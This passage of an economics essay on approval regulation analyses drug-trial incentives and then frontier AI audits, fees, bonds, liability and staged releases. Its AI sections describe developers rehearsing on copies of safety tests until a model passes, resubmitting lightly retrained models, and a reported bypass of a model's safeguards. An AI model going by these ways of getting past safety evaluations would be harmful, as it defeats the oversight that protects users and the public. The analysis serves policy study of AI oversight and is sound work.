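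The arrangement works only if the company believes the regulator's promise. After the trial, the regulator would always prefer to apply its usual standard, and a company that expected this would not run the trial. The model also assumes that the drug's toxicity is already known from early trials, that nobody learns about its efficacy from sales, and that the company actually runs the trial in return for early sales. But a company that is already selling its drug has a reason to delay a trial that might end those sales, and the FDA now requires companies to start confirmatory trials before it grants conditional approval.

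### Licences that widen with the evidence

Bates and colleagues base each licence on one completed trial and set its value at the trial's cost times an e-value. Chugg and colleagues extend the idea to trials where results arrive gradually and the company chooses when to stop. If a company in such a trial ran an ordinary 5% test after every batch of patients and stopped at the first pass, it would get an ineffective drug approved more than 5% of the time.

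They solve this by scoring the evidence with an e-process, a running score that averages at most 1 for an ineffective drug, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop. They prove that if the company receives its licence only at the end, the contract deters companies with ineffective drugs if and only if the licence's value divided by the cost of entry is an e-process.

The regulator can also widen the licence during the trial. The contract then has to be less generous, because the company keeps each extension even if later results are worse. The regulator sets milestones for the score and a reward for reaching each one. An ineffective drug has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching a score of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A company with an ineffective drug can therefore expect to earn, from each milestone, at most the reward divided by the milestone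 score. These maximum amounts must add up to no more than the cost of entry.

Suppose entry costs $10 million. The regulator could grant a licence for one group of patients, worth $50 million, at a score of 10, and extend it to everyone, for another $500 million, at a score of 100. A company with an ineffective drug would earn at most $5 million on average from each step. That is at most $10 million in total, the cost of entry, so the company cannot expect to profit. A company with an effective drug gets some revenue early, but its full licence is worth $550 million. If it had waited until the end and finished with a score of 100, the licence could have been worth $1 billion.

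In this model, companies pay the entire cost at the start. If each stage of the trial cost money, the rule would still deter ineffective drugs, but companies with effective ones might stop early. Bates and colleagues' own multi-stage contract includes such costs, but it requires a fixed number of stages. Both contracts depend on honest data. They also limit only what a company with an ineffective drug can expect to earn, not how much harm the drug does if the company wrongly believes it works and reaches a milestone by luck.

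### When the harm cannot be undone

Withdrawal and conditional approval both let the regulator observe a product in use and act on what it learns. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show when this is worth the risk. Suppose again that an activity reveals its effects after a year and could then run for four more, but that there is only a 30% chance that society gains 3 a year from it and a 70% chance that society loses 2 a year.

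The first year loses 0.5 on average. If the regulator can stop the activity at no cost, it lets the activity continue only if the effects are good, which adds 3.6 on average and makes the whole plan worth 3.1. The regulator will have to undo the activity 70% of the time, so each unit of undoing cost lowers the plan's value by 0.7. Once undoing costs more than about 4.4, the regulator should block the activity from the start. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that every activity with negative expected value has such a threshold. The threshold is higher when the regulator has more time left to use what it learns, and when the effects are more uncertain.

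Stopping an activity does not repair the damage it has already done. If a harmful activity did 10 of damage in its first year instead of 2, the average first-year loss would be 6.1, which is more than the later gain of 3.6 could offset. The regulator should then refuse permission even if it could stop the activity later at no cost.

The regulator may not control the cost of undoing, either. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm that can choose this cost after getting permission will set it higher than is best for society. Paying firms when a decision is reversed would remove the opposite problem, where fear of a costly reversal deters a worthwhile activity. In their earlier case, the firm stayed out because undoing would cost it 7, and a payment of 1 on reversal would be enough to bring it in. Society would gain 3 on average, compared with 2.5 if the regulator promised never to reopen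 the case.

Withdrawal is least useful when harm comes suddenly. In the main version of Henry and colleagues' model, bad news builds up gradually, so the regulator can act before most of the harm is done. In an appendix, they consider a bad product that causes no visible trouble until a serious accident reveals that it is bad. Suppose the regulator is 80% confident that a product is safe, and that an unsafe one has a 20% chance each year of its first accident. After five years without an accident, the regulator's confidence should rise to 92%. Because its confidence keeps rising until an accident happens, the evidence gives it no reason to withdraw the product before then.

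In that case, only the approval standard and liability can reduce the risk of the first accident. The model sets no limit on what the firm can pay, but if an accident would bankrupt the firm, liability would be a weaker deterrent and the approval standard would matter more.

Limiting a release helps only if the harm grows with the number of users. Xu and colleagues assume that it does, so conditional approval for a third of the market puts a third as many patients at risk as full approval would. If a single use could cause all the harm, limited approval would be little safer than full approval, and the regulator would need nearly as much evidence before granting it.

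## What drug approval shows about firms screening themselves

A company that drops a drug because it expects the FDA to refuse it files no application and seldom publishes its reasons. Researchers therefore have to test the models on what they can observe: how many drugs drop out of development, the reasons companies do give for stopping, which approved drugs turn out badly, and whether a useless drug could earn back the cost of its trials.

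### How many drugs never reach the regulator

Carpenter and Ting collected records on 32,216 molecules developed under US rules over about 30 years. Nearly half had not been tested in people. Of the 16,723 with reliable records of human trials, companies had submitted 2,789 (16.7%) to the FDA. The rest had been abandoned or left unresolved, so a few may have been submitted later.

Companies discard far more drugs than they submit to the regulator, as we would expect if they screen themselves. But they could discard about as many without ever considering the regulator's veto. Even in an unregulated market, fear of lawsuits or poor sales would give them reason to drop a compound that damaged the livers of the first volunteers, failed to shrink tumours, or worked no better than a cheap drug already on sale.

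Companies also drop drugs that work. In its model of drug development, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that a company continues with a drug if expected returns exceed expected costs. An effective drug can fail this test if it treats a rare disease.

Measuring the veto's effect would require knowing how many of these drugs their developers would have dropped without it. There is no comparison group, because every drug in the count was developed under the FDA's veto.

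### Why companies stop trials

Sponsors who stop a trial early can give a reason on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, used a language model to classify the reasons for 28,561 stopped trials. The most common reason was too few patients, at 37%. Only 7.6% stopped because the drug seemed not to work or the trial seemed unlikely to show that it did, and 3.4% stopped over safety.

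The mix of reasons differs in other collections of trials. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* covers 2,202 discontinued trials. The stated reason was low recruitment for 43% of them, a business decision for 12% and futility (the trial was unlikely to succeed) for 8%. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* covers 312 discontinued trials in mainland China. The most common reasons were commercial or strategic decisions (27%) and lack of efficacy (22%).

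Doubts about the drug may have contributed to more stopped trials than the minority these figures suggest, because the stated reasons may be incomplete. Drugs are more likely to succeed when genetic evidence links their biological target to the disease. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that such evidence was scarcer for trials stopped because of poor results, and also for trials reportedly stopped for lack of patients or for business reasons. They found no such shortage for trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected good and bad drugs alike.

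They infer that some sponsors, whatever reason they gave, had lost confidence in the drug. This is the closest these studies come to evidence of companies acting on private doubts. But doctors may have shared the doubts and referred fewer patients, in which case the stated reason was true. A sponsor that has lost confidence may also be worried more about sales than about the FDA.

Stopping a trial also doesn't always mean dropping the drug. Of the 312 Chinese trials, 90 later restarted. Conversely, a company can finish a trial, dislike the result and never apply for approval, and counts of stopped trials leave out that drug.

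Following drugs from one phase of trials to the next shows that companies are more likely to continue after favourable early results. A larger share of results are statistically significant in phase III than in phase II, and for large companies this selection explains almost all of the difference. For small companies, part of the difference remains unexplained, and the number of their phase III results jumps suspiciously at the 5% significance threshold, which could mean that some of them report results selectively.

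This is more consistent with Carpenter and Ting's assumption that firms sort themselves after seeing a test result than with the assumption that firms know their product's quality from the start. It doesn't show that the regulator's veto causes the sorting, because a disappointing trial also gives the firm reason to expect lower sales.

### Whether approval errors depend on the size of the firm

Carpenter and Ting tested their model less directly, by looking at which drug approvals later proved to be mistakes (Type I errors). They used a company's experience, measured by how many drugs it had previously taken into human testing, as a stand-in for low testing costs. Among experienced companies, the model predicts that Type I errors rise with experience when testing was short and fall when it was long. Among inexperienced companies, they expected no relationship between experience and errors.

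Nobody can observe a Type I error with certainty, so the study used two indirect measures. The first was the number of lines in a government audit describing serious changes to a drug's label after approval. It covered 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985. Half had no such lines, and the highest count was 48. The second measure covered 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, and counted a drug as an error if at least one other highly developed country had removed it from the market. By this measure, 6.1% of the drugs were errors.

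The table shows the main results for experienced companies. A positive coefficient means that errors rise with experience. A coefficient is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. The two data sets use different scales, so only the signs of their coefficients can be compared.

| Data | Length of testing | Drugs | Predicted sign | Coefficient | Standard error |
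|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Under 72 months | 18 | + | 0.173 | 0.071 |
| Audit | Under 96 months | 34 | + | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Audit | Over 72 months | 66 | − | −0.026 | 0.014 |
| Audit | Over 96 months | 50 | − | −0.059 | 0.023 |
| International | Under 120 months | 45 | + | 0.371 | 0.453 |
| International | Over 120 months | 205 | − | −0.362 | 0.179 |

All six coefficients have the predicted sign, which is encouraging because few people would have made this prediction without the model. The evidence is stronger for long testing, where two of the three coefficients are significant at the 5% level and the third falls just short.

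The evidence for short testing rests on 18 drugs. The regression gives each company its own baseline and adjusts for submission year and the length of hospital stays for the disease, so 18 drugs leave very little to compare. When the cutoff moves from 72 to 96 months, the sample grows to 34 drugs and the coefficient shrinks by almost 90%.

In the international data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a company's experience goes with a 9-percentage-point fall in the error rate after long testing. Carpenter and Ting note that this fall equals 97% of the sample's error rate. Taken literally, a moderately more experienced company would make almost no errors, which is hard to believe. The method also has to discard every company that never had a drug withdrawn abroad. A simpler linear regression keeps more of these companies, covering 286 drugs in all, and implies a fall of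 about 6 points, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

None of the coefficients for inexperienced companies differs significantly from zero, as predicted. This is weak support for the prediction, because some of the estimates are large and imprecise. One, from 31 drugs in the audit, is 0.440, more than twice the largest estimate for experienced companies in the same data.

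The choice of cutoffs is another problem. A drug tested for 100 months counts as long-tested under either cutoff in the audit data, but as short-tested in the international data. Carpenter and Ting say they tried many cutoffs, but they report only some of the results.

The measures of error are also open to doubt. A large company may sell its drug to more patients, so rare side effects show up sooner and the label changes, even if approval was the right decision at the time. A company may also withdraw a drug from a foreign market because it sells badly. Across roughly 1,000 drugs in the international data, with short and long testing combined, experience had no detectable relationship with errors. This is evidence against the idea that the long-testing result simply reflects large companies making safer drugs.

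The regressions include only approved drugs, so even a perfect version of this test would provide little evidence about the companies that gave up. It tests a side effect of self-screening: how the regulator's mistakes vary after firms have decided whether to submit their drugs. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that a fuller analysis would account for which drugs companies submit and which they abandon.

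Carpenter and Ting also tested the prediction that cheaper applications lead to fewer Type I errors. A 1992 law introduced application fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers. Reviews became faster, though trials did not, and the sales gained from earlier approval far outweighed the fee. They therefore treat the law as having made applications cheaper.

In all four regressions, longer reviews went with more errors, contrary to the common worry that faster reviews let through more bad drugs. The relationship was statistically significant only in the two regressions that counted a drug as an error if it had failed to enter at least five highly developed markets. This may be the weaker measure, because companies sometimes choose not to enter a market. Other changes in the same years, such as better methods of detecting hazards before approval, could also explain the pattern.

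### Whether a useless drug could pay for its own trials

Another approach is to put real costs and profits into the break-even condition. This can show whether a company that knew its drug was useless would have a financial reason to test it anyway, but it can't show what companies actually do.

Bates and colleagues make this calculation for three simplified versions of FDA approval, assuming that late-stage trials cost $50 million in total. The first requires two successful trials, as the FDA usually does. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of a favourable significant result in each, so it passes both 0.0625% of the time, or once in 1,600 attempts. The second requires one trial with a stronger result. The third, modelled loosely on accelerated approval, requires success in at least one of two trials. The last column adds the profit at which a company with an ineffective drug would break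 even.

| Route | Ineffective drug passes | Expected gain if approval earns $1 billion | If $10 billion | If $100 billion | Break-even profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million | $80 billion |
| One stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million | $10 billion |
| Either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion | $1 billion |

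A drug would need an extraordinary market to be worth the gamble on the usual route, but only ordinary commercial success on the loosest one. Bates and colleagues say the FDA is normally stricter than this, but they cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it approved after one trial succeeded and another failed. They also worry about a published proposal to accept false-pass rates of 1% to 30%, depending on the disease, because it ignores how looser standards would change which drugs companies choose to test.

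The results depend heavily on trial costs. Published estimates range from a median of about $20 million for a single phase III trial to averages above $250 million for a drug's whole phase III programme. Bates and colleagues chose a low figure because a company hoping for a fluke would run small, cheap trials. If the trials cost $255 million instead, the break-even profit on the loosest route would rise from $1 billion to about $5.2 billion.

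The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which would make the gamble less attractive.

Another objection comes from a rebuttal in The Cancer Letter to a similar calculation for cancer drugs. A new drug almost always has to pass phase II before it enters phase III. If an ineffective drug has a 10% chance of passing phase II and a 2.5% chance of passing phase III, it has only a 0.25% chance of passing both. The company must also pay for the work before phase III.

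Whether this objection succeeds depends on when the company learns that its drug is bad. If it knows from the start, it must count the cost and risk of every phase. If it begins to doubt the drug only after getting through phase II by luck, the earlier money is already spent and only the cost of phase III matters. Bates and colleagues point out that the supply of abandoned drug candidates seems endless, and some of these will already have been through early trials.

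Tetenov uses the same kind of arithmetic to estimate that a false-pass rate of about 15% would deter useless drugs. He divides $119.2 million, the average cost of phase III trials, by $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, taken from a confidential survey of companies. He uses research spending in place of profit because another study had found that the two were about equal on average. He had no figures for individual drugs.

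The 15% is therefore a rough benchmark, and it may be too low, because he uses the average profit of approved drugs and a useless drug would probably earn less. Still, requiring two successful trials is about 240 times as strict as this benchmark, and more than 40 times as strict as his 2.7% figure for the best-selling tenth of drugs. By this reckoning, the FDA's usual standard has a wide margin of safety against companies that know their drugs are useless. The risk comes from accepting weaker evidence for drugs with very large markets.

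### Whether the 5% threshold fits the market

Hossain and colleagues use public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines to estimate their critical threshold, at which a firm breaks even on a drug that is only as good as the existing treatment. At around the median revenue in each category, this threshold is close to 5%, a level the FDA commonly uses.

Dividing cost by revenue gives nearly the same answer. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost of $141 million is 4% of the median revenue of about $3.5 billion, and the cost of enrolling patients brings the total closer to 5%. For cancer drugs, the fixed cost of about $650 million is 5% of $13 billion, within the $10 billion to $15 billion that such a drug may earn over its lifetime. For vaccines, $886 million is 5% of about $18 billion, near the middle of a range from $6.9 billion to $36.9 billion.

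A cancer drug expected to earn only $5 billion would have a critical threshold between 10% and 20%, so a 5% standard could keep some effective drugs off the market. Hossain and colleagues suggest that regulators who want cheaper drugs could relax the threshold for some products or subsidise trials.

The match they present as support for their model is weak evidence. They have no data on which companies decided to run trials and which stayed out. They explain the match by saying that companies adjust their prices and trial sizes to make a profit under the FDA's standard. If so, 5% would look well chosen even if the agency had picked it arbitrarily. The model also has a single test at 5%, whereas the FDA usually requires two successful trials, which are much harder to pass by luck.

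The fixed costs are another problem, because they include research that a company may have paid for long before it decides whether to run the final trial. The false-pass rate that would deter the company therefore depends on when it learns that its drug is useless, even if the drug and its market stay the same. If it finds out that its cancer drug is useless when only $50 million of spending remains, and $13 billion is at stake, that rate is 0.4%, not 5%.

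### What remains untested for drugs

There is good evidence that drug companies do most of the discarding themselves, and that poor early results make them more likely to drop a drug. The cost calculations also make it plausible that a company would rarely gain by putting a drug it knew to be useless through two full trials. But none of these studies shows that companies dropped particular drugs because they expected the FDA to refuse them.

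A convincing test would need a change in the approval standard for some diseases but not others, and records of which trials companies started and abandoned before and after. Companies' own forecasts from before the change would be better still, because they could show whether the drugs companies stopped pursuing were the ones they already doubted.

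## Do testing costs make AI developers screen themselves?

Late-stage drug trials usually cost too much to be worth running on a drug the company knows is useless. AI developers pay much less for safety tests and can earn billions from a successful model. Applying the break-even condition to AI requires an assumption about how much a successful model would earn, and it supports only inferences about developers' incentives, not findings about what they do.

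### The price of a test and the value of approval

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, gives rough cost estimates for audits of different depths. An audit that relies heavily on the company's own statements might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that takes months and repeats some of the company's tests might cost $1 million or more. Continuous auditing could cost several million dollars a year.

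Other figures are similar in size. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. OpenAI paid for them, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

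The prize is harder to estimate. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the third-quarter 2026 revenue of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $16.95 billion, most of it from tokens. The company made an operating loss, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme. That is about $2.5 billion for the quarter from all its models together.

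Suppose approval of one new model is worth $1 billion in profit over the six months before a successor replaces it. The table also shows a prize of $5 billion, roughly what all of Anthropic's models would earn in six months at the adjusted margin. The last two columns give C/R, which is also the false-pass rate needed to deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous.

| Testing | Cost (C) | C/R if the prize is $1 billion | C/R if the prize is $5 billion |
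|---|---|---|---|
| Limited audit, top of the estimated range | $600,000 | 0.06% (1 in 1,700) | 0.012% (1 in 8,300) |
| Audit lasting several months | $1 million | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| A year of continuous auditing (assumed cost) | $5 million | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| All three of METR's lines of work for a year | $15 million | 1.5% (1 in 67) | 0.3% (1 in 333) |

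If approval is worth $1 billion, a limited audit costing $1 million would deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous only if the model had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The audit would have to be almost as hard to pass by luck as the FDA's usual two trials, which an ineffective drug passes once in 1,600 attempts. If the audit passed 5% of dangerous models, the developer would expect to gain $49 million by submitting its model.

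These costs leave out the developer's own staff and computing. But the developer would run many of its tests anyway, and the break-even condition counts only the extra cost of seeking approval. Either way, testing takes a much larger share of spending for drugs. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* attributes 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug to safety testing and quality assurance. The $15 million in the table is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter.

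A regulator could raise the testing cost C by charging a fee. If the test passes 5% of dangerous models and approval is worth $1 billion, the test and fee together must cost at least $50 million to deter developers with dangerous models. At that cost, a developer with a safe model that has an 80% chance of passing would still expect to gain $750 million. But a small developer whose safe model would earn only $40 million would not apply.

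A fee of 10% of the prize would suit both developers, but the regulator can't observe the prize and developers would understate it. Bates and colleagues' menu of licences could avoid this problem by letting each developer choose its own fee. A regulator with the power to limit profits would then cap the developer's profits in proportion to that fee. With a 5% test, a $2 million fee would buy a licence worth up to $40 million, and a $50 million fee would buy one worth up to $1 billion.

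A bond is cheaper for developers with safe models. The developer deposits money and loses it only if the model fails. In the $1 billion example, a bond of $53 million is enough to deter the developer with the dangerous model, because that developer would lose it 95% of the time. The developer with the safe model would lose it 20% of the time, at an average cost of about $11 million. A small developer would still have to raise the full deposit.

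Protecting auditors' independence could make the problem worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that someone other than the audited company pay for the more demanding audits. If taxpayers or donors paid, the developer's cost, C, would be close to zero and deter nobody. Developers could instead pay a levy into a common fund for each submission, which would keep auditors independent without removing the cost.

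### When delay counts as a cost

Waiting for test results can cost a developer far more than the tests. The longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). If a model earns $1 billion over 26 weeks, or about $38 million a week, a three-week delay would cost about $115 million, more than 100 times the price of a $1 million audit.

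This loss should not be added to C, because delay reduces the prize only for models that pass. A model that fails would have earned nothing during those three weeks, since the developer could not have sold it. A developer with a dangerous model would face a 5% chance of $885 million instead of $1 billion, so it would still apply. Adding the loss to C would raise C/R to almost 12% and wrongly suggest that a 5% test would deter dangerous models.

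Delay deters a developer only if a failed application holds up something else it could sell, such as a repaired version of the same model. Suppose the repair takes eight weeks, and the repaired version is sure to pass and would sell equally well. The developer can repair the model first or submit the dangerous version now. If the dangerous version passes, the developer starts selling eight weeks earlier, which is worth $308 million. If it fails, the developer starts the repair three weeks late and loses $115 million.

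With a 5% chance of passing, submitting the dangerous version brings an average gain of $15 million and an average loss of $110 million, so the developer repairs the model first. With a 30% chance, the average gain is $92 million and the average loss is $81 million, so the developer submits the dangerous version. But if its engineers can work on the repair while the test is running, failing the test causes no delay, and submitting is worthwhile even with a 5% chance. A drug company can't do this, because it can't turn a useless molecule into an effective one during a trial.

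### Another attempt is cheap

A drug company that wants another chance to pass usually has to pay for another trial. An AI developer may only need to train the model a little more or add a filter, and then pay to run the test again.

An existing test can be very cheap to run. One pass through a set of programming tasks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found average costs of $13 to about $450, depending on the benchmark, but estimated that running one expensive model on the costliest benchmark would cost $20,000. These benchmarks measure capability, not safety, and a thorough safety test also needs expert staff.

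Suppose each official attempt costs $1 million and a dangerous model has an independent 5% chance of passing each time. The developer would need 20 attempts on average, so it would expect to spend $20 million to win a $1 billion prize. In practice, it would need more attempts, because versions of the same model would often fail for the same reason. But trying would still be profitable unless it needed 1,000 or more attempts on average.

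Even a large fee for each attempt may not help if the developer can rehearse on a close copy of the official test. If each rehearsal costs $20,000, the developer can keep adjusting the model until a version passes, at an average total cost of $400,000 if the attempts are independent. It can then submit that version, which will probably pass the official test too. The fee works only if the official test differs enough from the rehearsal. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes private test sets and secure environments that stop companies from watching auditors run the tests.

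The regulator could also limit resubmissions. With three independent attempts, a safe model that passes each attempt 80% of the time would have a 99% chance of approval, and a dangerous one would have a 14% chance. At $1 million an attempt, a 14% chance is still worth taking for the developer, so the limit reduces Type I errors without making developers screen themselves.

A waiting period after each failure gives the developer more to lose. In the repair example, the developer with a 5% chance of passing would gain $15 million on average by submitting the dangerous version while working on the repair. If a failure barred it from selling any version for an extra week, it would lose about $37 million on average, so it would repair the model first. For a developer with a 30% chance of passing, the wait would have to be about four weeks. A waiting period is easier on a small developer than a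 flat fee, since its lost sales would be smaller, but a company with only one product might run out of money while it waits.

Both limits require the regulator to recognise a resubmitted model. A drug regulator can identify the molecule, and Carpenter and Ezell list this ability among the conditions that make approval regulation workable. An AI developer could avoid either limit if it could retrain a model slightly and submit it as a new product. But if the regulator treated every successor as the same product, one failure could hold up models that were safer.

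Events in June 2026 show how fast a developer can change a model, although they did not involve a failed approval test. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. Fable 5 returned less than three weeks later, on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the reported method of bypassing its safeguards more than 99% of the time, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

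After the withdrawal, the forecasting company FutureSearch kept its central forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. That suggests a short absence may cost less than the $38 million a week assumed earlier. But FutureSearch expected the models to return, so its forecast is weak evidence of what a permanent refusal would cost.

### When the more dangerous model earns more

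Hossain and colleagues expected bad drugs to earn less than good ones. Dangerous AI models may instead earn more than safe ones, because the ability that makes a model dangerous may also be what customers pay for.

Anthropic's Mythos-class models went on sale at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus models, according to FutureSearch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of simulated experts to estimate how much the same models help attackers. The panel estimated a 26% chance of turning a known software flaw into a working attack in a given week with Mythos, compared with 14% with Opus 4.6. These figures do not prove that danger and profit generally rise together, since the stronger model may cost more to run and safeguards may prevent misuse.

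Suppose a dangerous model would earn $3 billion and has a 30% chance of passing, while a safe one would earn $1 billion and has an 80% chance. Before testing costs, the developers expect:

- dangerous model: 0.30 × $3 billion = $900 million
- safe model: 0.80 × $1 billion = $800 million

No testing cost can deter only the developer with the dangerous model. If testing costs less than $800 million, both developers apply. If it costs between $800 million and $900 million, only the developer with the dangerous model applies, which is the opposite of what the regulator wants. A fee has the same problem, because both developers pay the same amount.

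A bond or liability can separate a developer with a dangerous model from one with a safe model, because the developer with the dangerous model is more likely to lose the bond and is the only one who pays for harm. The table assumes that the test costs $1 million.

| Extra charge | Developer with the dangerous model expects | Developer with the safe model expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$899 million | +$799 million |
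| Fee of $850 million | +$49 million | −$51 million |
| Bond of $1.3 billion, lost on failure | −$11 million | +$539 million |
| Liability averaging $3 billion for a dangerous model after release | −$1 million | +$799 million |

The bond is larger than the safe model's prize. A company like Anthropic could afford it. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. A small developer would need a bank or insurer to guarantee it, and might not find one.

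Liability costs the developer of a safe model nothing in this example, but it depends on courts tracing the harm to the model. If courts did so only half the time, damages would have to average $6 billion in those cases. A small developer would go bankrupt before paying that much, so liability would deter it less than it would deter a large developer. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many industries have both approval regulation and liability. In this example, each would make up for a weakness in the other.

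A more accurate test would also help. If only 10% of dangerous models passed, a developer with a dangerous model would expect $300 million before costs, and any testing cost between $300 million and $800 million would separate the two developers. But with a $1 million test and no other charge, the false-pass rate would have to be below about 0.03% to separate them.

### When the developer does not know

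All these charges deter a developer only to the extent that it suspects its model is dangerous. Suppose nobody knows which models are dangerous, but everyone knows that 20% are. The test passes 5% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. A developer then expects its model to pass 65% of the time:

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.65

With a $1 billion prize, testing costs below $650 million don't make developers screen themselves, because every developer still applies. But the test provides evidence, since a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.5%. The veto is useful here only because the regulator refuses the models that fail.

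How much developers know probably depends on the type of danger. According to the technology news site The Next Web, Anthropic learned of Mythos's hacking ability from internal testing, so it had private information before release. Developers may know much less about how a model will behave when it has more freedom than it had in their tests.

Some harm also occurs before a developer has anything to submit for approval. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A veto over release does not directly control how developers use models internally. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.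 They would then see some of the developer's private information directly, instead of relying on the developer to reveal it by not applying.

Cheap testing could make developers better informed about their models. McClellan finds that a regulator does better against a firm that knows its product's quality, which suggests that cheap testing would help the regulator, provided developers can't hide the results. But a developer that expects to be liable only for dangers it knew about may prefer not to look for them. Making developers liable for harm regardless of what they knew would give them a reason to look.

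### Restraint without a veto

Developers sometimes hold models back even when no regulator has formally refused them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too powerful for public release. According to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, it was the first model the company had publicly judged too risky. Selected partners got early access to find weaknesses in their software. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Mythos-class models on general sale.

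*The Oracle's Gambit*, from July 2026, models this kind of staged release as a game. A developer chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers can use it too. The two sides then race to repair or exploit software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a released patch.

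Giving both sides a better model at once does little for defenders, because attackers also get faster and have fewer steps to complete. Across five models from GPT-4o to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best policy in the main calibration gives defenders a 24-week head start, which lowers the frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. If only one flaw is at stake instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. Anthropic's nine-week head start was shorter than either, though the game leaves out safeguards a developer can add before public release.

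The game doesn't show that a profit-seeking developer would choose to wait, because Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer values defenders' gains as much as its own. They also chose the developer's loss from delay by trying a range of values, not by measuring it. They settled on 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a wholly unprotected flaw. Over a 24-week delay, the developer loses 1.2 and defenders gain 3.48. A developer that valued defenders' gains at less than about a third of its own would rather release immediately than wait 24 weeks.

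Anthropic may care about more than profit. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against a stated public purpose. Caution may also be good for business, and Nolan suggests that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run. We can't tell from one case which of these motives led Anthropic to withhold the model, or whether fear of later regulation contributed.

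Such restraint seems to depend on competitors. The Next Web reports that Anthropic revised its safety policy to promise only to match rivals' efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, likewise reads the company's share prospectus to mean that it will not slow frontier development on its own. A veto that applied to every developer would reduce this worry, but only about rivals within the regulator's reach.

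A developer can also change a model instead of holding it back, though the change may be too small. Suppose removing cyberattack material from a model's training cuts its score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the previous model scored 30%, the new one keeps more than four-fifths of the improvement, and a regulator with a strict limit on hacking ability might still refuse it.

If developers can make safer versions without losing many sales, a veto can work even when testing is free. Suppose a developer can submit either the dangerous model, which is worth $3 billion if approved and has a 30% chance of passing, or a safer version with an 80% chance. The dangerous model's expected value is $900 million, so the developer would prefer the safer version if it were worth more than $1.125 billion once approved, even though that could mean giving up as much as 62% of the $3 billion. The developer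 would switch to the safer version rather than drop out, whereas a company with a useless drug might drop out. This no longer works if the developer can keep resubmitting the dangerous version at little cost.

### Which company should meet the standard

Smaller specialist companies often adapt another company's general-purpose model for uses such as medical screening and sell the final product. A regulator could put the safety requirement on the specialist or on the company that trained the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

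In the model, the general-purpose developer invests in safety first, the specialist then adds more, and the two share the revenue. Suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches 1.0 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9. The general-purpose developer can add no safety of its own and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. The specialist does so, because it still makes a small profit, but it has no reason to go further. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The general-purpose developer's profit rises to 0.90 and the specialist's drops to 0.09, so the smaller company bears nearly all the cost of the rule.

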